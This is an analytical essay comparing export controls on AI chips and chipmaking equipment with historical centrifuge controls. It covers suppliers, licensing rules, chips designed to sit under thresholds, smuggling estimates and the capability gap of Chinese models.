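Engineers arrange an AI chip's tens of billions of transistors with electronic design software. Most of the software for advanced chips comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA. The finished design usually goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the leading accelerators. Samsung and Intel also run very advanced factories. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, is some years behind.

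The factory builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

w = kλ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and seldom falls much below 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water under the lens, a method called immersion, to reach an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

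ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each machine produces EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, and Zeiss, also German, supplies the mirrors. Lasertec of Japan dominates the market for machines that use EUV light to inspect the patterned masks. Customers can buy immersion DUV machines from either ASML or Nikon.

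A factory without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, as SMIC has done. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so each working chip costs more. The factory is in much the same position as a centrifuge builder who has to use aluminium instead of steel.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold the model's numbers. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of connections that carry data out quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC or a specialist such as ASE or Amkor then mounts the memory beside the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The data centre's owner joins thousands of accelerators with switches and optical cables, which come from many companies, including several large Chinese ones.

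### Who restricts what

The table lists the main restrictions on sales to China, the country that most of these rules are aimed at.

| Input | Main suppliers | Main controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | American licence for software used to design the newest type of transistor |
| EUV machines | ASML | Dutch licence; ASML has never delivered one to China |
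| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Dutch and Japanese licences |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | American, Japanese and Dutch licences for the more advanced types |
| Chip factories and packagers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | American rules on whose advanced chips they may make or package |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | American licence, including for memory made in South Korea |
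| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD; Huawei in China | American export licence and Chinese import licence |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and many others | Mostly ordinary telecoms and encryption rules |

No equivalent of the NSG keeps a common control list for AI hardware, so the United States applies its own export law abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a foreign company may need an American licence to sell a listed item that it made with American technology. American officials had no such authority over Chinese ring magnets in 1996. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so the rules cover South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips.

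In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export licensing agency, added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to its controls. It also clarified its controls on software keys that unlock items such as design tools, much as the NSG controls codes that unlock frequency converters.

The main American rules on accelerators depend on the buyer as well as the destination. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even if it operates outside China. The government confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, described in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

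American officials used to presume that they would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026 they have reviewed applications for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter may send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The NSG's dual-use guidelines do not require a laboratory test or limit sales in proportion to domestic supply.

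### Controlling a chip that never crosses the border

AI accelerators, unlike centrifuges, can be used remotely. A company in Shanghai can train a model on accelerators in Malaysia and receive the result over the internet, whereas a state that wants enriched uranium has to take physical delivery of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

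Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. With the rest of their servers, they would draw about 1 megawatt, the same as the faster of the two centrifuge plants that Union Carbide described in 1960. Developers of leading models use many times more chips, so the rule also covers much smaller customers. The rule counts sites together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting an order.

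The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Khan network supplied Libya through several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Factories and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre accelerators unless the evidence shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. An NSG licensing officer makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a centrifuge part is "especially designed or prepared", but with the burden of proof reversed.

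### The other governments

The Netherlands has required a national licence for certain DUV machines since September 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced that more types of DUV machine would need a licence from 7 September 2024. The government extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025, according to its *Klever* (2025).

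The Dutch rules define the machines by technology or performance, according to CSIS's English translation, *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. One measure is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. The 2023 rule applied to machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. Overlay is a sensible measure because a factory that exposes a layer several times needs the patterns to line up.

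Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, with simpler procedures for friendly countries. South Korean companies must notify their government, or get its approval, before they transfer memory-making methods that it classes as "national core technology". The American rule restricts finished high-bandwidth memory more directly.

Some members of Congress want the allies to do more. The proposed MATCH Act would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to China (van Gerven 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). Allies would have 150 days to adopt American standards before their companies faced penalties (葉 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news article). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. Tokyo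 Electron, Nikon and Canon would come under similar pressure. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 5 December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would stop sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

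China restricts both imports and exports. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2025 it did the same for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Precision machines need these magnets, so China can respond to controls on one input by restricting another. Iraq and Libya had no comparable leverage over their suppliers.

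China also limits what its own companies may buy. In July 2026 it was preparing to allow some H200 purchases to ease a shortage of chips for training, while still aiming for self-sufficiency, according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 units, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. It is unclear how that fits with the January rule, under which American officials still presume they will refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

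By November, Nvidia had again stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in its third quarter, and it forecast no more such sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Pakistan, by contrast, was always keen to receive its inverters. Orders give an exporting government less warning when the buyer's government decides which ones companies may place.

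### Better and worse chokepoints than centrifuge parts

The first two rows of this table are centrifuge inputs, for comparison. The judgements in the last three columns are approximate.

| Input | Suppliers | Ordinary trade | Substitutes | Time to copy | Can a number separate harmful from ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel | Several countries | Small | Aluminium, carbon fibre | Years | Fairly well |
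| Frequency converters | At least 21 possible countries in 1978 | Very large | Generators, home-made converters | Months to a few years | Poorly |
| EUV machines | One company | Chip factories only | DUV with repeated exposures | Perhaps a decade or more | Unnecessary, because the whole class is controlled |
| Immersion DUV machines | Two companies | Large | Older DUV machines | Many years | Partly, by overlay |
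| High-bandwidth memory | Three main companies | Mostly AI and supercomputers | Slower memory, or memory on the processor | Several years | Fairly well |
| Accelerators | A few leading designers | Very large | More of a weaker chip | Several years | Separates strong from weak, not harmful from harmless |
| Design software | Three main companies | Large | Older or pirated versions | Years | Partly |
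| Advanced packaging | Several companies | Large | Less dense packaging | Years | Poorly |
| Networking | Many companies | Very large | Ordinary data-centre equipment | Short | Poorly |

EUV machines are a much stronger chokepoint than any centrifuge part. ASML built its first full prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. Union Carbide's small team had a centrifuge cascade running within 15 months. Kemp's argument that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge therefore does not closely fit EUV, although it may apply better to older lithography and to networking.

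Chipmaking machines also need spare parts and regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers. By restricting servicing, a government can affect machines exported years ago, which is much harder with a lathe or a flow-forming machine. This is why the MATCH Act debate covers maintenance as well as sales.

Accelerators are closer to frequency converters because they have many civilian buyers, including hospitals, banks and film studios. The same chip can run a product recommendation system or help to design a weapon, so a performance threshold can identify powerful chips but can't show which customers are dangerous. The November rule exempts recommender systems based on their use rather than their hardware, so someone has to check how the chips are used.

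A buyer who cannot get the best chip can also use more of a weaker one, just as an enrichment plant can use more IR-1 centrifuges. The larger number requires more electricity, memory and networking, and may be easier to notice. But linking thousands of weak chips is much less efficient than linking slow centrifuges, because the chips lose time moving data between them.

A centrifuge from 1960 can still make bomb material, because the amount of uranium in a bomb has not changed much. For AI, nobody has established a fixed amount of computing above which it becomes dangerous, and better software lowers the amount needed for a given task. A threshold for chips therefore needs revision far more often than the NSG's 600 hertz threshold, which has stayed the same since Britain's 1978 control.

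### Two chips that fitted under the line

The first American rule, issued in October 2022, covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept their processing performance the same, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

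A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the controls. The link speed no longer mattered, and a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. To catch weaker chips that a buyer could combine, the new rule also covered two lower ranges:

- a score of at least 2,400, with at least 1.6 points per square millimetre of chip;
- a score of at least 1,600, with at least 3.2 points per square millimetre.

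Nvidia then made the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-digit operations a second. Its score is

148 × 16 = 2,368

The chip's figure of 2,368 is just over 1 per cent below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9, which is below 3.2. The chip passed both tests, as the company evidently intended.

| Chip | Processing performance | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
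|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review since January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is faster. Memory speed matters when a chatbot writes an answer, because the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each word or part of a word. If the model occupies 70 gigabytes and serves one user, the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can read the model about 57 times a second. The H100 can read it about 48 times, so the H20 produces text about a fifth faster.

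When a chip serves many users, it can read the model once and work on all their answers together, so processing performance matters more. In a simple calculation with 8-digit numbers, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users, and the H100 is also far better for training. The threshold therefore held back training much more than it held back running a finished model for small numbers of users.

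According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the American government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The January 2026 rule limits memory speed as well as processing performance, which addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed. The processing limit of 21,000 is less than 1 per cent above the MI325X's performance, which suggests that officials set it to fit chips already on sale. To qualify for the easier review, a chip must also have been available in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limit.

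Britain and the NSG never faced quite this problem with centrifuge parts. Sellers could offer steel or converters just below a threshold, but few had a customer valuable enough to justify a new product. Nvidia had such a customer, and it could reduce one feature of a chip while barely changing another.

### If computing moves away from GPUs

The American entry covers accelerators of many kinds, including neural processors and processors that compute inside memory. A control limited to GPUs would miss the different designs that Google and others use. Most of these accelerators are digital chips made in the same factories as GPUs, so the same chokepoints apply. High-bandwidth memory is an exception in some cases. For example, Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps much of its data on the chip.

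Less conventional hardware would change more. Photonic processors multiply numbers by altering the strength or timing of light. The channels that carry the light are usually about half a micrometre wide, more than ten times the smallest feature that an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure, so a factory doesn't need EUV to make them. An analogue processor stores each of a model's numbers as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When a voltage V crosses a conductance G, the current is their product, and a shared wire adds the currents:

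I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

This sum is the basic operation of an AI model, and the chip performs it without moving the stored numbers. Mythic, an American company, built such processors with a 40-nanometre process, which is far from the most advanced. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which stay idle until they have a signal to send. Some use old manufacturing processes, but Intel built its Loihi 2 chip with a process that needs EUV.

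| Input | Photonic | Analogue | Neuromorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Not for the optical parts | Often unnecessary | Depends on the design |
| High-bandwidth memory | Probably, for large models | Less, if the model fits on the chips | Less, if the model fits on the chips |
| Advanced packaging | Yes, to join optical and electronic chips | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Design software | Yes, with specialist optical tools | Yes | Yes |
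| Networking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

High-bandwidth memory would remain the most useful chokepoint for photonic hardware, because light is hard to store and a large model still has to be held in memory. Packaging would also be a useful chokepoint. EUV lithography would matter much less, although the electronic chips around the optical ones might still benefit from it. Networking would be just as necessary, but it has too many suppliers to be a good chokepoint for any of these designs.

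The new inputs would be hard to control. Photonic processors need lasers and modulators, which telephone and internet companies buy in large numbers, and analogue processors can use a type of memory found in cars and household appliances. Restricting the older factories that make such parts would disrupt far more ordinary trade than the British officials of 1978 feared inverter controls would.

The performance formula would also work badly for analogue chips, because electrical noise limits the precision of an analogue signal and leaves it with no exact number of digits. If a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and its maker rates the precision at four digits, it scores 4,000 and falls below the 4,800 threshold. At eight digits, the same chip scores 8,000 and needs a licence. The density test is even less suitable. It counts only the area of chips with the three-dimensional transistors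 that modern factories make, so a processor from an older factory may have no countable area.

Regulators could instead measure how quickly a machine runs a standard AI model, and the independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule could do the testing. Manufacturers might then tune their products to do badly on that model, so the laboratories would need to use several models and change them often.

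Digital chips still do nearly all large-scale AI work, including training large models. But tight controls on GPUs give a restricted buyer more reason to invest in alternatives, such as photonic or analogue hardware, that need neither EUV nor high-bandwidth memory. When Iran moved from steel to carbon fibre rotors in its second-generation centrifuge, carbon fibre was already on the NSG's list. AI hardware controls don't yet have an equivalent entry for photonic or analogue parts.

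## What the centrifuge record predicts for AI hardware controls, and what has happened

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, long enough to compare the results with the history of centrifuge controls. The table lists five expectations based on that history and, for each, a result that would count against it.

| Expectation | Centrifuge case behind it | What would count against it |
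|---|---|---|
| Controls delay more than they deny | Pakistan made HEU by about 1983 despite some 300 American protests | China still has few advanced chips after several years |
| Governments widen their lists after a failure | The NSG adopted its dual-use list after Iraq's programme came to light | Lists stay the same, or shrink, after a known evasion |
| Buyers move upstream to materials and tools | Iraq ordered machine tools; Pakistan bought inverter parts | Buyers keep looking for finished chips |
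| One unwilling supplier state undoes a control | China sold Pakistan ring magnets | A control holds because every supplier refuses |
| Purchases give warning even when nobody can stop them | Britain learnt of Pakistan's plans from an order | Large diversions leave no trail |

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

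The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful supply chains:

total smuggled = known diversions that reached China / share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows what share of diversions is detected, and the report allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If known diversions amounted to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at an 80 per cent detection rate and 2 million at 10 per cent. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year. The two methods' median estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both methods rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips.

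The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of the total. One involves servers made by Supermicro, an American company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If courts reject either set of allegations, the estimate will need a large revision.

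*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American prosecutors had charged eleven people in four other cases since November 2025.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported under false labels | Overseas from the United States |
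| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, which sent at least $510 million of them to China | Southeast Asia |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Los Angeles, then Kuala Lumpur |

The dollar figures measure different things, so adding them would be misleading. Fortune (2026) reported that Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder accused of leading that scheme, has pleaded not guilty. One company was named Janford Realtor, as if it were an estate agency. British officials would have recognized these methods in 1978, when Pakistan's embassy said its inverters were for a textile mill.

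Some buyers may also have stocked up before new rules took effect, as Iraq did. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales to most of the world, was due to apply from 15 May, but President Trump scrapped it that month and it never applied. Malaysia was also building data centres, so ordinary demand may explain part of the rise.

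### Delay, denial and memory

Smuggling has not closed the gap in total computing capacity. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that the amount of new capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the gap can be expressed as time:

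9 months × log₂(72 / 10) ≈ 26 months

By the same method, if a third of China's computing was smuggled, smuggling saved it about five months. Both figures are rough. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without controls, so the 26 months don't measure what the controls achieved.

The evidence on accelerators fits the prediction that controls cause delay. China has obtained advanced chips, but fewer than it wanted and often at a higher price. EUV lithography machines are an exception, because ASML has never delivered one to China, a more complete denial than any supplier group achieved for a centrifuge part.

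China's own production is harder to judge. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei would make 1.9 million Ascend accelerators and Nvidia would sell China another 1.9 million weakened chips, mainly H20s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had imported about 1.5 million H20s when the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Those H20s had the processing performance of only about 220,000 H100s, so counting chips can greatly overstate a country's computing capacity.

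A count of processors can also mislead if high-bandwidth memory runs short:

finished accelerators = min(processors, memory stacks / stacks per accelerator)

Suppose a company has a million processors and each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory. With only four million stacks, it can finish 500,000 accelerators, and making more processors won't help. A centrifuge program has the same problem when its frequency converters are ready before its rotors. Because the United States restricts sales of this memory to China, Chinese manufacturers depend on stockpiles, smuggling or new domestic production.

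Memory is a plausible bottleneck for Chinese accelerators, but public evidence does not establish how many it has delayed. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply chain disruption, though that finding is not specific to memory.

### Moving upstream, and renting

China is moving upstream, mostly by trying to make the tools itself. In 2022 SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV, using repeated exposures. CSIS reports that Huawei is trying to replace American components and design software, and was reportedly testing a prototype EUV machine. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and begin volume production in 2027.

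Those dates are targets, and CSIS published them before anyone could check them. ASML took about 13 years to go from full prototypes to customers' mass production. Chinese engineers know the method works, which should save them some time, but a working prototype does not show that a factory could run the machine reliably every day.

Many buyers did not behave as expected. All the prosecutions described above concern finished chips or servers. Iraq could buy a flow-forming machine more easily than a good rotor, but a Chinese AI company can get a smuggled server much more easily than a lithography machine, and can put it to use much sooner.

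Other companies turned to hardware abroad instead of importing it. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use foreign data centres at the time. The centrifuge record contains no precedent for this, because nobody could rent centrifuges abroad and bring home the product as data.

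### Lists that grow and shrink

Regulators have widened the controls after failures. The United States tightened its chip thresholds in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips to fit just below the old ones. It added the remote-access rule in November 2026, about 17 months after the report of the engineers with their hard drives. The export licensing agency presented that rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

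Part of that rule "restores prior license requirements" for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, after an earlier decision had removed them. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Trump administration had also loosened other controls by scrapping the Diffusion Rule and later allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 with a 25 per cent tariff. Meanwhile, Congress considered a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips remain in authorised places.

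The NSG never alternately tightened and loosened its centrifuge lists like this. Its members must agree unanimously, which slows additions but also protects them from a change of government in one country. Most AI chip controls depend on American law, so the US government can close or reopen a gap quickly.

A sudden restriction can also push trade into the black market. After the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites. The most sought-after model was Nvidia's B200, which is more powerful than the H20. Some of those sales might have happened anyway, but companies had more reason to buy smuggled chips once they could no longer buy the H20 legally.

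### Unwilling sellers and busy ports

No supplier state has undercut the controls on EUV machines as China undercut those on ring magnets, because the Dutch government, the only one with direct control over ASML, has refused to license EUV sales to China. Dutch officials object to American pressure over older machines, but that dispute has not led to another seller of EUV machines.

Accelerators have leaked mainly through countries that do not make them. Malaysia is the most important example, though its government has shown some willingness to control the trade. In 2025, under American pressure, it began to require permits for shipments of American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials later caught servers falsely declared as electrical components. In 2003, when a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for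 Libya, Malaysia had no general law controlling such exports.

Cooperation has costs for Malaysia. Bankers said about half the financing deals for its planned data centres had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A government in that position has a reason to keep inspections light, even if it agrees with their purpose.

China is the clearest example of an unwilling state, since its law does not forbid reselling chips that the United States restricts. This may also weaken controls on other countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer to send restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, including one that says it gets them from Malaysia. These offers do not prove that any chips were delivered. But if Huawei makes enough accelerators to export them in large numbers,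 other restricted buyers will have a supplier whose exports Washington cannot license, much as Pakistan had in the 1990s.

### Warnings in the records

Chip buyers have left plenty of evidence. Procurement records from Chinese universities and research institutes show that they obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade. The group also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

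Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Two countries' records can also disagree when goods travel through a third, because one may record where the goods were made and the other where they went next. Servers with ordinary processors could also account for some of the difference.

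Software may also suggest which hardware a developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such signs do not indicate whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

These warnings do not have quite the same value as those about centrifuges. An order for inverters could reveal that Pakistan had an enrichment programme at all, whereas everyone knows that China has AI companies. Records of chip purchases can reveal who is buying, by what route and roughly how many, but often late. According to Epoch AI, however, the American government had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public indictment, so officials evidently knew enough to act before they could prosecute.

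### How far Chinese models trail

People often judge chip controls by how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

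The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held.

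The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide to ability.

None of these gaps isolates the effect of chip controls. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon faces no export controls on chips for its American data centres, so its model must trail for other reasons, such as the company's skill, its spending or its choice of what to release.

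Company secrecy also distorts the comparison, because American and Chinese laboratories may both have stronger models that they have not released. Even with a perfect measure of today's gap, analysts could not tell how large it would have been without controls, or whether the policy was weak or smugglers and rented data centres had undermined a strong one.

Better algorithms can also narrow a gap in model capabilities even if a gap in chips remains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

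A rough calculation puts that number in perspective. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, the number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

This is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled computing alone. China probably has enough chips for a training run of that size, if one company can gather them in a suitable data centre. But a laboratory also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could limit how many ideas Chinese researchers test and how many people can use their models, even when the best model scores well.

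### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Supporters of chip controls can argue that chips are easier to control than centrifuges were, because EUV machines have a single seller and no centrifuge part did. Old chips, unlike old centrifuges, also lose much of their value as rivals build larger systems. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of accelerators by 2030. A country might assemble 100,000 from smuggled, weakened and domestic chips, but it would struggle to assemble millions that way.

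That forecast assumes the largest training runs keep growing quickly. Kaplan's figures make this less certain but do not refute it, because a company can use better algorithms and more chips together. CSIS also warns that national totals can mislead, since China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to compete.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI has no input like enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others. This overstates the difference. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, and by Kemp's account nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge. By that standard, an EUV machine is easier to withhold than enriched uranium. The article is more convincing when it says that controls only delay competitors, which supporters who have studied centrifuge controls should also expect.

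It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI increases gradually. This difference can favour controls. A programme that obtains just enough centrifuges for one bomb has achieved most of what it wanted, whereas a control that stops half the chips is still useful if each additional chip adds some value. The argument would change if one AI breakthrough gave its owner a decisive advantage, because a few chips that evaded the controls might then be enough.

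Chatham House makes a different case, that greater efficiency has made hardware controls outdated. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than American rivals despite having limited computing power. Greater efficiency need not defeat controls meant to preserve a lead, because the country with more chips can use the better methods too, but it eventually defeats controls meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year or less.

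The scale of civilian trade is a harder problem to solve. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) centres on the contrast between nuclear programmes, which have relatively clear lines between peaceful and military activity, and AI, which has none. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5 per cent or 90 per cent, but the same AI system can help design a medicine or a poison. Licensing officers can examine customers and concentrate on very large orders, as they do with frequency converters, but they will still delay many harmless projects, as Malaysia's developers have found, and miss small dangerous ones.

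Klyman and Piliero also point out that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread. Enriched uranium, by contrast, cannot be copied, and each additional bomb needs more of it. Chip controls still have some effect after an open release, because every running copy of a model needs hardware. They can limit someone who wants to run millions of copies or train a much better model.

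Hardware controls do little against someone who needs only a few copies of an AI model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each. The American rule on remote access applies from about 760 H200 chips, far more than an attacker with that budget would need.
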